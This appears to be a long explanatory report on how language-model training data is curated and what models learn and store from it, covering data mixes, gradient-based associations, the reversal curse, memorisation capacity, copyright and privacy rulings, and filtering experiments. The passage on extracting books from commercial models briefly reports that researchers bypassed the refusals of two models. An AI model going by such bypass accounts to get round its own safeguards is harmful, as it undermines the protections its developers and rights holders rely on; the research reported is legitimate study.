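| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with mathematical notation | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The average for web pages hides large differences. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked each topic's pages by quality score. It discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In effect, this restores the repetition that the search for copies had removed, but only for pages the classifier rates highly.

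Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions by training many small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixes. They fitted formulas that predict test performance from the proportions, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average, limiting any source to roughly four to seven passes. The chosen mix favoured science, mathematics and software over other web topics, and Python over other programming languages. The choice of tests affects the result, and the team got three different mixes when it optimised for general questions, mathematics or code alone. A subject that no test covers can therefore easily lose its share of the mix.

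### Selecting text for midtraining

Midtraining uses about a sixtieth as much text as pretraining, so a small dataset can make up a meaningful share of it. The Olmo team tested most candidate datasets by continuing to train a model on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of ordinary web text. It then compared the result with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text. The team kept datasets that raised scores in the areas it wanted to improve, even though gains in mathematics and code could weaken general knowledge.

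The team labels about 58% of the text in the final midtraining mix synthetic, and other companies' models wrote or rewrote much of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, Alibaba's Qwen wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and the mix also includes reasoning by Google's Gemini. For one dataset, the team took 7,500 practice problems from a mathematics test and generated 100 similar ones for each.

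This limits what people can learn from even a fully open corpus. Anyone can search Olmo 3's training text, but not that of GPT-4o mini or Gemini. If Olmo 3 picked up a mistake or a habit from one of those models, outsiders can trace it only as far as that model's output.

### What developers disclose and why they hold back

The leading companies publish much less. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists publicly available internet data, data obtained through partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It names no websites or partners and gives no proportions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, and the section on data and training takes up at most two.

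Other companies have been similarly brief. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for models including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Google's report on Gemma mentioned filters for harmful and low-quality content but gave few details. These reports date from 2023 and 2024, when descriptions were already becoming vaguer, according to the survey. Disclosure is voluntary, apart from the summaries that some laws now require.

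Developers keep their curation methods secret partly because they compete with each other, and Penedo and colleagues describe these methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Finding out which filters work takes far more computing than running them. To test their choices for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on specialised chips. Competitors can now copy the results without repeating the tests.

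Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their sources. *CS336 Lecture 13*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, points out that most text on the internet is under copyright, that training involves copying it, and that a website's terms may forbid automated collection even when anyone can read the pages. The legality of such copying is still disputed, and rights holders could use a detailed list of sources to find out whether a developer had used their work.

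Training on other models' output adds a contractual risk. The Olmo team wanted to use a mathematics dataset that a Llama model had rewritten, but Meta's licence would have required any model trained on it to have "Llama" in its name. The team used Qwen to rewrite the same source text instead, and published its reasons. A company that had ignored such terms would have good reason to keep its mixture secret.

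## How training turns patterns in text into associations

Curation changes how often particular words follow others in the corpus. Training then pushes the model to reproduce those frequencies, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match them. The model thus learns associations, which are tendencies for one piece of content to make another more likely in the output. For example, if sentences about engineers usually continue with "he", the model learns to continue them with "he" too.

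### Why matching the counts gives the lowest loss

Suppose the words "The engineer said that" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "he" 70 times and "she" 30 times, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. When the token y comes next, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = log(sum of e^score over all tokens) − score of y

Differentiating the first term gives the token's softmax probability, and differentiating the second gives −1 if the token is y and 0 otherwise. Adding the two gives the rule from the "dogs chase" example, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened.

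Now average over all 100 occurrences. For "he", the gradient is p − 1 in 70 of them and p in the other 30, so the average is p − 0.7. The same holds for any token:

average gradient for a score = predicted probability − observed frequency

A model that starts by giving each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2 for "he" and +0.2 for "she". Each update moves a score against its gradient, so "he" rises and "she" falls until their probabilities match their shares in the training examples, 0.7 and 0.3. If "he" overshoots to 0.9, its gradient becomes +0.2 and later updates lower it. The average loss is 0.693 when "he" has a probability of 0.5, 0.611 at 0.7 and 0.765 at 0.9, so too much confidence gives a higher average loss here than an even guess.

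No model, however large, can get below 0.611 for this context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives the same kind of lower limit, the entropy of the observed frequencies, for a whole set of training text. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that the best predictor for any fixed context is the histogram of what followed it. Strictly, only the contexts that the model processes during training count, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) points out. The calculation does not depend on how many engineers are men, or on what the developer would like the model to assume.

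Ordinary curation can change the target without anyone thinking about pronouns. The table starts from the original counts each time:

| Change to the corpus | "he" | "she" | Best probability of "he" | Gradient for "he" if the model still gives it 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The search for near-copies removes 40 copies of a page with "he" | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Ten of the 30 pages with "she" rank highly for quality, so the developer includes seven copies of each | 70 | 90 (20 + 70) | 0.44 | +0.26 |

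Some changes to the training text have a much smaller effect. If filtering with C4's list of offensive words removed these sentences at the rates Stranisci and Hardmeier measured for Western men and women, the best probability of "he" would rise only from 0.700 to 0.704.

### How an association spreads to similar contexts

A language model has to do more than match the counts in its training text, because most contexts never recur. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining covered about 6 × 10¹² tokens. A table of counts would have no entry for most new sentences, and for a context that occurred once, it would give a probability of 1 to the token that followed it.

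A model can handle new contexts because they all pass through the same weights. In the earlier example, one update after "dogs chase" added (0.0755, 0.151) to the output row for "cats". Suppose the vector after "wolves chase" is (1.2, 1.6), close to the (1, 2) after "dogs chase". The same update raises the score of "cats" there by

0.0755 × 1.2 + 0.151 × 1.6 = 0.33

The rise after "dogs chase" itself was 0.38, so "wolves chase cats" gets most of the same increase even if it never appears in the corpus. A context with the vector (2, −1) gets no increase, because 0.0755 × 2 − 0.151 × 1 = 0. The more closely two contexts' vectors line up, the more an update for one affects the other.

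Sharing weights across contexts helps only if similar contexts have similar vectors. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) builds this into its mathematical model by placing words with related meanings close together, so that they lead to similar predictions. In a real model, training adjusts the vectors along with the rest of the model. Because contexts share weights, developers cannot expect to change one association in isolation. For example, training on new text about engineers may affect what the model writes about architects.

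### The reversal curse

A language model can learn an association in one order without learning the reverse, even when the reverse follows trivially. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded in many ways. When the training sentences put the description first, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions in the same order and 0.1% in the opposite order. When they put the name first, it answered 50.0% and 0.0%. When given the description from one of these name-first facts, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

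The gradient explains much of this failure. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the film title more likely after her name, because the title is what the model has to predict, but no update makes her name more likely after the title. The failure is in what training stores, since a model can work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers could not check OpenAI's training data, so they treated this result as tentative. The problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare. A corpus may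 contain an obscure fact in only one order. Training on reversed text as well as the original reduced the problem.

Later experiments narrowed down the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the models understood inverse relations, and that training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used training methods in which models fill in hidden words. On facts about fictional celebrities, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% for one model and 86% for another. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the training never hid the name that answered the reversed question. Even in the successful models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

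A model may be able to answer reversed questions without training on the exact reversed sentence, though. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training text that included "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no new information, but the accuracy of a model with a billion weights on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 50%. They do require the model to predict "Alice", although never after "Bob".

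Frontier models still show a version of the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that they handle reversed questions well in multiple-choice form but struggle to produce the answer themselves. An auditor who asks about a fact in only one direction could wrongly conclude that the model never learned it.

### Common names come first

Early in training, a model's weights barely distinguish one context from another, so the gradients push each token's score towards its overall frequency in the corpus. This suggests that the model should at first favour common words whatever the question, as Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*.

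The researchers asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears three times as often in the training text. The models had 163 million weights and were trained on 1.1 billion tokens, mostly natural text with varying amounts of added sentences that made correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a formula to predict the model's answers from three factors: which name had appeared more often so far in training, which came first in the question, and which country was actually larger. They then removed each factor in turn to see how much less accurately the formula predicted the answers.

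| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency | Position in the question | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No such phase | Within 1,000 steps |

Relying on frequency is reasonable at first, because large countries tend to appear more often. To test whether word counts caused the frequency phase, Chan and colleagues selected training text in which all the names appeared about equally often. In the study's ICML 2026 abstract, based on slightly smaller models, they reported that the phase then disappeared. In the more cautious November version of the paper, they reported that it became much weaker with evenly balanced natural text, and nearly vanished only when the added sentences were balanced too. Models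 trained on balanced text also learned the correct comparison sooner. Even late in training, models trained on ordinary text did better when the right answer was the more common name.

Balancing the names meant choosing different documents, which might, for example, replace articles on American politics with articles on fruit in Madagascar. That change of subject could account for some of the effect.

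The same order appeared in the OLMo 2 models. After 9 billion tokens, frequency best predicted the 32-billion-weight model's answers on 15 of 18 question types, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. On country size, that model began to use the true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model did so after about a trillion. The two smaller OLMo 2 models never did. Nobody altered the OLMo 2 training text, so the evidence that frequency causes the first phase comes only from the small models trained with added sentences.

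### Retraining on altered text

Because OLMo 2's checkpoints and training data are public, researchers can return to a point in training, edit the next batch of text and resume from there. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models in *Rewriting History* (2025).

One experiment tested a bias similar to the "he" and "she" example. The test sentences came in pairs, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model had to identify whom the pronoun referred to. The researchers picked pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype for the correct profession. They then found training documents that mentioned those professions, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender and retrained. This changed less than 1% of the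 tokens and reduced the bias in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female professions. The pronouns only had to appear in the same document as the profession, not refer to the person in it.

In another experiment, researchers tested facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". For facts that a model had learned by a given checkpoint, they replaced the documents in the preceding batch that mentioned both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

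Text that mentions two names together therefore helps a model learn the connection, but it is not the only source. The model may have seen the pair in earlier batches, which the researchers did not edit, or combined information from several documents. The researchers also edited only short stretches early in training, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in the finished model.

### How word frequencies affect test scores

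Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how much of a model's score on a test depends simply on whether the corpus uses the test's vocabulary. Their measure compares the two sets of word frequencies:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the test, and P(w) is its frequency in the corpus. If the test contained only "he" and "she" in equal numbers, a corpus with the same proportions would score 1 bit, while one with 70% "he" and 30% "she" would score 1.13 bits, which is a worse match.

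Researchers trained models of three sizes on up to four corpora and gave them ten tests. Models scored higher on a test when their training corpus matched its vocabulary better. This held even in cases where the older C4 corpus produced higher scores than FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM's corpus, which have better reputations. The connection exists partly because the testing program selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, which gives familiar wording an advantage.

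Corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so the team also selected documents from within a single corpus. They kept the documents that best matched seven of the tests, then trained new models on 70 billion tokens from each selection and, for comparison, from the unfiltered corpus. With DataComp-LM's corpus, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement. The improvements were fractions of a bit, so the largest gain for the smaller of two models was about 4 points. Scores on four other tests showed no consistent trend. Leaked test questions do not explain most of the gain, because 3.4 of the 4.1 points remained after the researchers removed documents that shared long runs of words with the tests.

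Word frequencies were no longer informative for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. This is unsurprising because they ignore word order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have identical word frequencies.

### What word statistics leave unexplained

Training pushes a model to match the frequencies of words in its training text, but getting close to them may require elaborate internal calculations. This could explain how a model solves a new mathematics problem, which seems unlikely to come from counting words alone. To predict the number after "the total comes to" in thousands of different problems, working out the sum is far more effective than remembering which numbers are common. The derivation gives the best answer for contexts that recur in the corpus, but provides little information about the method a model uses for new ones.

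Associations can still affect whether a model uses an ability it has. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this with the instruction "Think step by step", which often improves answers to mathematics problems. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining corpus for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. They then compared it with a model trained on the unedited text, using a set of 500 mathematics problems:

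| Instruction | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12% | 15% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6% | 17% |

The new phrase worked about as well as the old one, although it doesn't describe a way to solve anything. The old phrase also kept working, perhaps because the model had learned it from its pretraining data, which the researchers did not edit.

A second edit had a larger effect. In Olmo 3's midtraining text, 83% of the worked reasoning written by other models begins with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout and trained a model on the edited text. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, while a model trained on the original text solved 2.4%. On one problem, the latter model responded to "Chicken" by making up a question about chicken nuggets.

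These edits changed which words triggered reasoning but left the worked solutions in the training text, so they show how a model learns when to reason, but not how it gets the right answer. The results may be unusually strong because Olmo 3's training text so often pairs reasoning with the same opening. The researchers found no effective opening for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The same study partly explains what post-training adds. Starting the released base model's answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its score from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% that reinforcement learning achieved. Reinforcement learning had also made this kind of opening much more likely, and after the first two tokens, the base model and the reinforcement-trained model made similar predictions given the same preceding text. In this case, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from making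 the model more likely to use an ability it already had.

That result may not hold for commercial assistants. Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Fine-tuning on examples still pushes the model towards the frequencies in its text, but reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that score well. If answers with "she" always scored higher than answers with "he", the updates would keep pushing the probability of "she" towards 1, whatever the counts in the corpus, unless the developer added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kim and colleagues say it would take a separate controlled study to find out whether the influence of a corpus's vocabulary survives post-training.

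## What the weights store: facts, copied text and the limits of capacity

A model has no access to its corpus after training, so if it can name a capital city or recite a song without help from the input, that information must come from the weights. Researchers estimate that each weight can hold a few bits. Together, the weights can hold far less than a whole corpus but enough in principle for thousands of books, so the limit does not settle whether a model contains a copy of any particular work. Courts in Munich and London have reached different conclusions on that question.

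### Two measures of capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun. Because these details were random, a model had to store them rather than infer them. The details come to 47.6 bits per person, plus about 4 bits for the name when there are 10 million people. The researchers trained models of up to 500 million weights on short biographies that gave the details in varied wording.

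They then checked what probability each model gave to the correct details, ignoring the rest of the sentence. For a birth city, where p is the probability of the right answer,

bits stored = log₂ 200 − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives the right city out of 200 a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits. At a probability of 0.5 it has stored 6.6 bits, and if it guesses evenly among the cities it has stored none. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model would need about 258 million weights to store the facts about all 10 million people.

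Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used text that contained no facts at all. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The better a model has memorised a string, the lower its loss on that string:

bits memorised = 704 − total loss on the string, in bits

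As the researchers added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore hold about 5,100 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

The two experiments measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they know, treats the second figure as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use when asked about them in new words, and did not count memory of the phrasing. Morris and colleagues counted anything that made an exact string easier to predict. The result also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris's method to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight.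 In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

Models store facts less efficiently from real training text than from invented biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, their models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With a special token in front of the useful text, the models stored half as much as without the junk. A page's web address might have a similar effect by helping a model learn which sources are worth storing. Curation can therefore affect how many facts a model retains as well as which ones it sees.

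Estimates of how many weights it takes to store real knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

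### Why most of the corpus cannot fit

Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 / 8 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 gigabytes.

If a token averages four characters of one byte each, the training text takes up

15,000,000,000,000 × 4 = 60 trillion bytes, or 60 terabytes.

The text is almost 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the same corpus at about 7 terabytes on disk, which would still be more than 1,900 times the capacity. Even if a program could compress the 60 terabytes to a tenth of their size, the model could store less than a thousandth of the result.

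The calculation is only a rough guide, because it applies a figure from models with at most 20 million weights to one 400 times as large. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more for the model to store its whole corpus word for word.

The limit on total capacity does not determine whether a model has stored any single text. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 such novels uncompressed. Storing that many would leave no room for grammar, facts or anything else, but a model could spare the space for a few.

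### Where facts sit

The most influential account places facts in the MLP, the second part of each layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes it as a kind of lookup table. Each neuron has a key, which is its set of weights in the first matrix, and a value, which is its set of weights in the second. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the vector:

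output = sum over neurons of (match between input and key) × value

Suppose the incoming vector is (1, 2) and the MLP has two neurons. The first has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 0). Its match with the input is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the neuron adds 2 × (3, 0) = (6, 0). The second has the key (1, −1) and a match of −1, which the MLP sets to zero, so this neuron adds nothing, whatever its value. The 2020 paper proposes that keys detect patterns in the text and that values raise the probability of the tokens that usually follow those patterns.

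In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used this idea to look for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the probability it gave to "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer much less likely, and restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a particularly strong effect.

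They then edited the MLP in one of those layers with a method called ROME, so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. If k is the key for "Space Needle", v is a value that leads to "Paris", and W is the second matrix, the simplest version of the edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to kᵀq, so the output stays the same if q is perpendicular to k and changes if q is similar to k. ROME includes a correction that reduces the effect on keys the model often uses. The edited model also gave the new location when prompts were reworded, and the method left most other facts unchanged.

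A successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was in the edited layer, or that it has gone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) edited facts at many layers, using ROME and other methods, to test whether the earlier researchers had found where the model kept a fact and replaced it. The choice of layer affected whether an edit worked, but knowing where the noise experiment had located a particular fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. One likely reason is that every layer adds its result to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute without removing it.

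Language models can store facts without MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLPs from some of their models, leaving only attention in each layer, and these models still stored about 2 bits per weight after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. This suggests that MLPs help models learn facts faster, but that facts will be stored in whatever weights are available.

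More recent work has returned to the lookup-table account to interpret models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the MLP's own keys and values with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to find concepts in a model's activations. The keys and values were almost as easy to interpret. This makes the account useful for finding concepts, but it does not give auditors an index for looking up facts.

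### Which passages a model memorises

A model memorises text by matching the frequencies in the corpus, without any special mechanism. In a distinctive passage, such as the middle of a well-known song, the next word is the same every time, so the model learns to give it a probability near 1. No word gets a probability that high after "Once upon a time", because the phrase has thousands of continuations.

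To reproduce a long passage, a model must be almost certain of nearly every token. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing 50 in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99, the chance is 61%. Training on each copy of a passage adjusts the weights in the same direction, so the model is more likely to become this certain of repeated text. Removing near-copies of documents reduces the repetition, but it doesn't remove a famous line quoted on thousands of otherwise different pages.

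A model can predict a passage well without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may correctly complete a sum it has never seen. For real text, they therefore compared each model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text, and counted only the bits that the tested model saved beyond the reference. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the tested model has memorised 80 bits. If both predict a cliché equally well, the count for that cliché is zero.

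By this measure, models memorised more of each passage when they were larger and less when they were trained on more text. Models trained on small datasets could complete every passage they had seen, but those trained on large datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from general skill at predicting text. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates and used passages of only 64 tokens, so their results don't directly cover a bestselling novel, which may appear many times in a commercial corpus.

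Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments to test how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised some books almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which the researchers could recover nearly word for word. Because memorisation varies with the model and the book, both sides in the copyright lawsuits were making claims that were too broad.

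*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether books could be extracted from four commercial models whose weights are not public (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3). Gemini and Grok continued the text of books when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals, and some attempts to recover a book failed. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the text is absent from the weights, and a failed attempt is not conclusive, since a different method might have succeeded.

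### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright law gives authors control over reproductions of their work, and on 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich decided that a set of weights can be a reproduction. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, by the European Audiovisual Observatory's count. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on computers in Germany. The summary lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

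The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno argued that its weights held only learned patterns and could not contain even 1% of the training data. According to Conventus Law, the court rejected this argument because GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six compositions. The court also cited research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. Its reasoning fits the capacity estimates, which limit how much a model can store in total but leave room for a few popular works.

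The court relied on the model's output as evidence. GEMA had given Suno the lyrics, title and style of each song but nothing about its melody, and the model produced the original melody. The court concluded that the melody could only have come from the model. GEMA had to repeat some prompts up to 176 times to get a match, which Suno called provocation. But a model that draws tokens at random can store a song and still produce it rarely, and a long melody is unlikely to match by chance even once in 176 attempts. The court refused to appoint an expert, noting that Suno had offered no other explanation.

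An exception in EU copyright law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In the Suno ruling, the Munich court held that this exception covers the copies needed to assemble a corpus but not works memorised in the weights. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. The ruling was not final when Conventus Law described it, and Suno could still appeal.

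The High Court in London ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI decision. Getty dropped its claim about training because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The court rejected this argument because an infringing copy must be a copy, and it found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

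The two courts reached seemingly contradictory conclusions from different evidence. According to Barry Sookman (2025), Getty did not try to show that the weights included its works. It argued that it only had to show that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The London court therefore never had to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's, and its finding about one image generator is weak evidence about a language model that can reproduce a book. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for November 2026.

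Some lawyers think the Munich court was wrong about what counts as a copy. A guest post on the law blog IPKat, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Under that test, a song the model reproduces in response to an ordinary request would count, while a passage that only a determined researcher can recover might not. Whether the weights contain a copy could then depend on the filters around them. That makes the test hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters.

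The EU's Court of Justice may not decide soon whether weights contain copies. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised it on a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini had used its news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar still gave provisional views on them, including that developers may generally train on protected works under the data-mining exception. The judges have yet to rule, and if they follow his advice and set the training questions aside, they will not need to decide whether weights contain copies.

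### Personal data in the weights

Privacy law also depends on what the weights store. If a model's weights contain personal data, the EU's data protection rules apply to the model as well as the corpus. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because its weights are just numbers, and told regulators to decide case by case.

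Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data directly from the model or that users could obtain it through their questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. Limited capacity does little to help a developer meet this test, because a ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, which nine or ten weights can hold at 3.6 bits per weight.

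Under the opinion, regulators should also consider who can access the model. A company might therefore be able to show that a model is anonymous while only its own staff can use it, but not after publishing the weights. Better extraction methods could have the same effect even if the model has not changed.

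## Experiments that add or remove training text

A model that can recite a song must have learned it from training text, but most behaviour is harder to trace to a source. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, thousands of documents could have contributed, and so could post-training. The strongest test is to train the same model twice, changing only the text in question, and compare the results. Finding suspicious text in a corpus is weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved the same way without it.

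### The cost of a controlled comparison

Nadkarni and colleagues kept their costs down by editing short stretches of OLMo 2's training. Changing the text from the start of training costs much more. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each run. At the roughly $2 per chip-hour that Olmo 3's training cost, each run would cost about $40,000, even though the models trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 3. The team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starting weights, so small differences between its models may be due to chance.

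In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saved computation by fitting ten experiments into one training run. They retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text, and compared it with the original. In one experiment, they added test questions to the training text. Four copies of each question inflated the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies by 19. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and confirmed their findings.

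Experiments in the same training run may affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this with short runs of further training and found negligible interactions. Their method suits small, unrelated changes. Removing a whole subject from the corpus could affect every other experiment in the run, so it still requires a separate model.

### Removing a dangerous subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing training text could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects that are not dangerous in themselves.

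The first stage of their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that a Llama model had compiled from biology papers. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a classifier checked the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. That must have included a lot of harmless biology, because when the team used the classifier on the midtraining text, it let through nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

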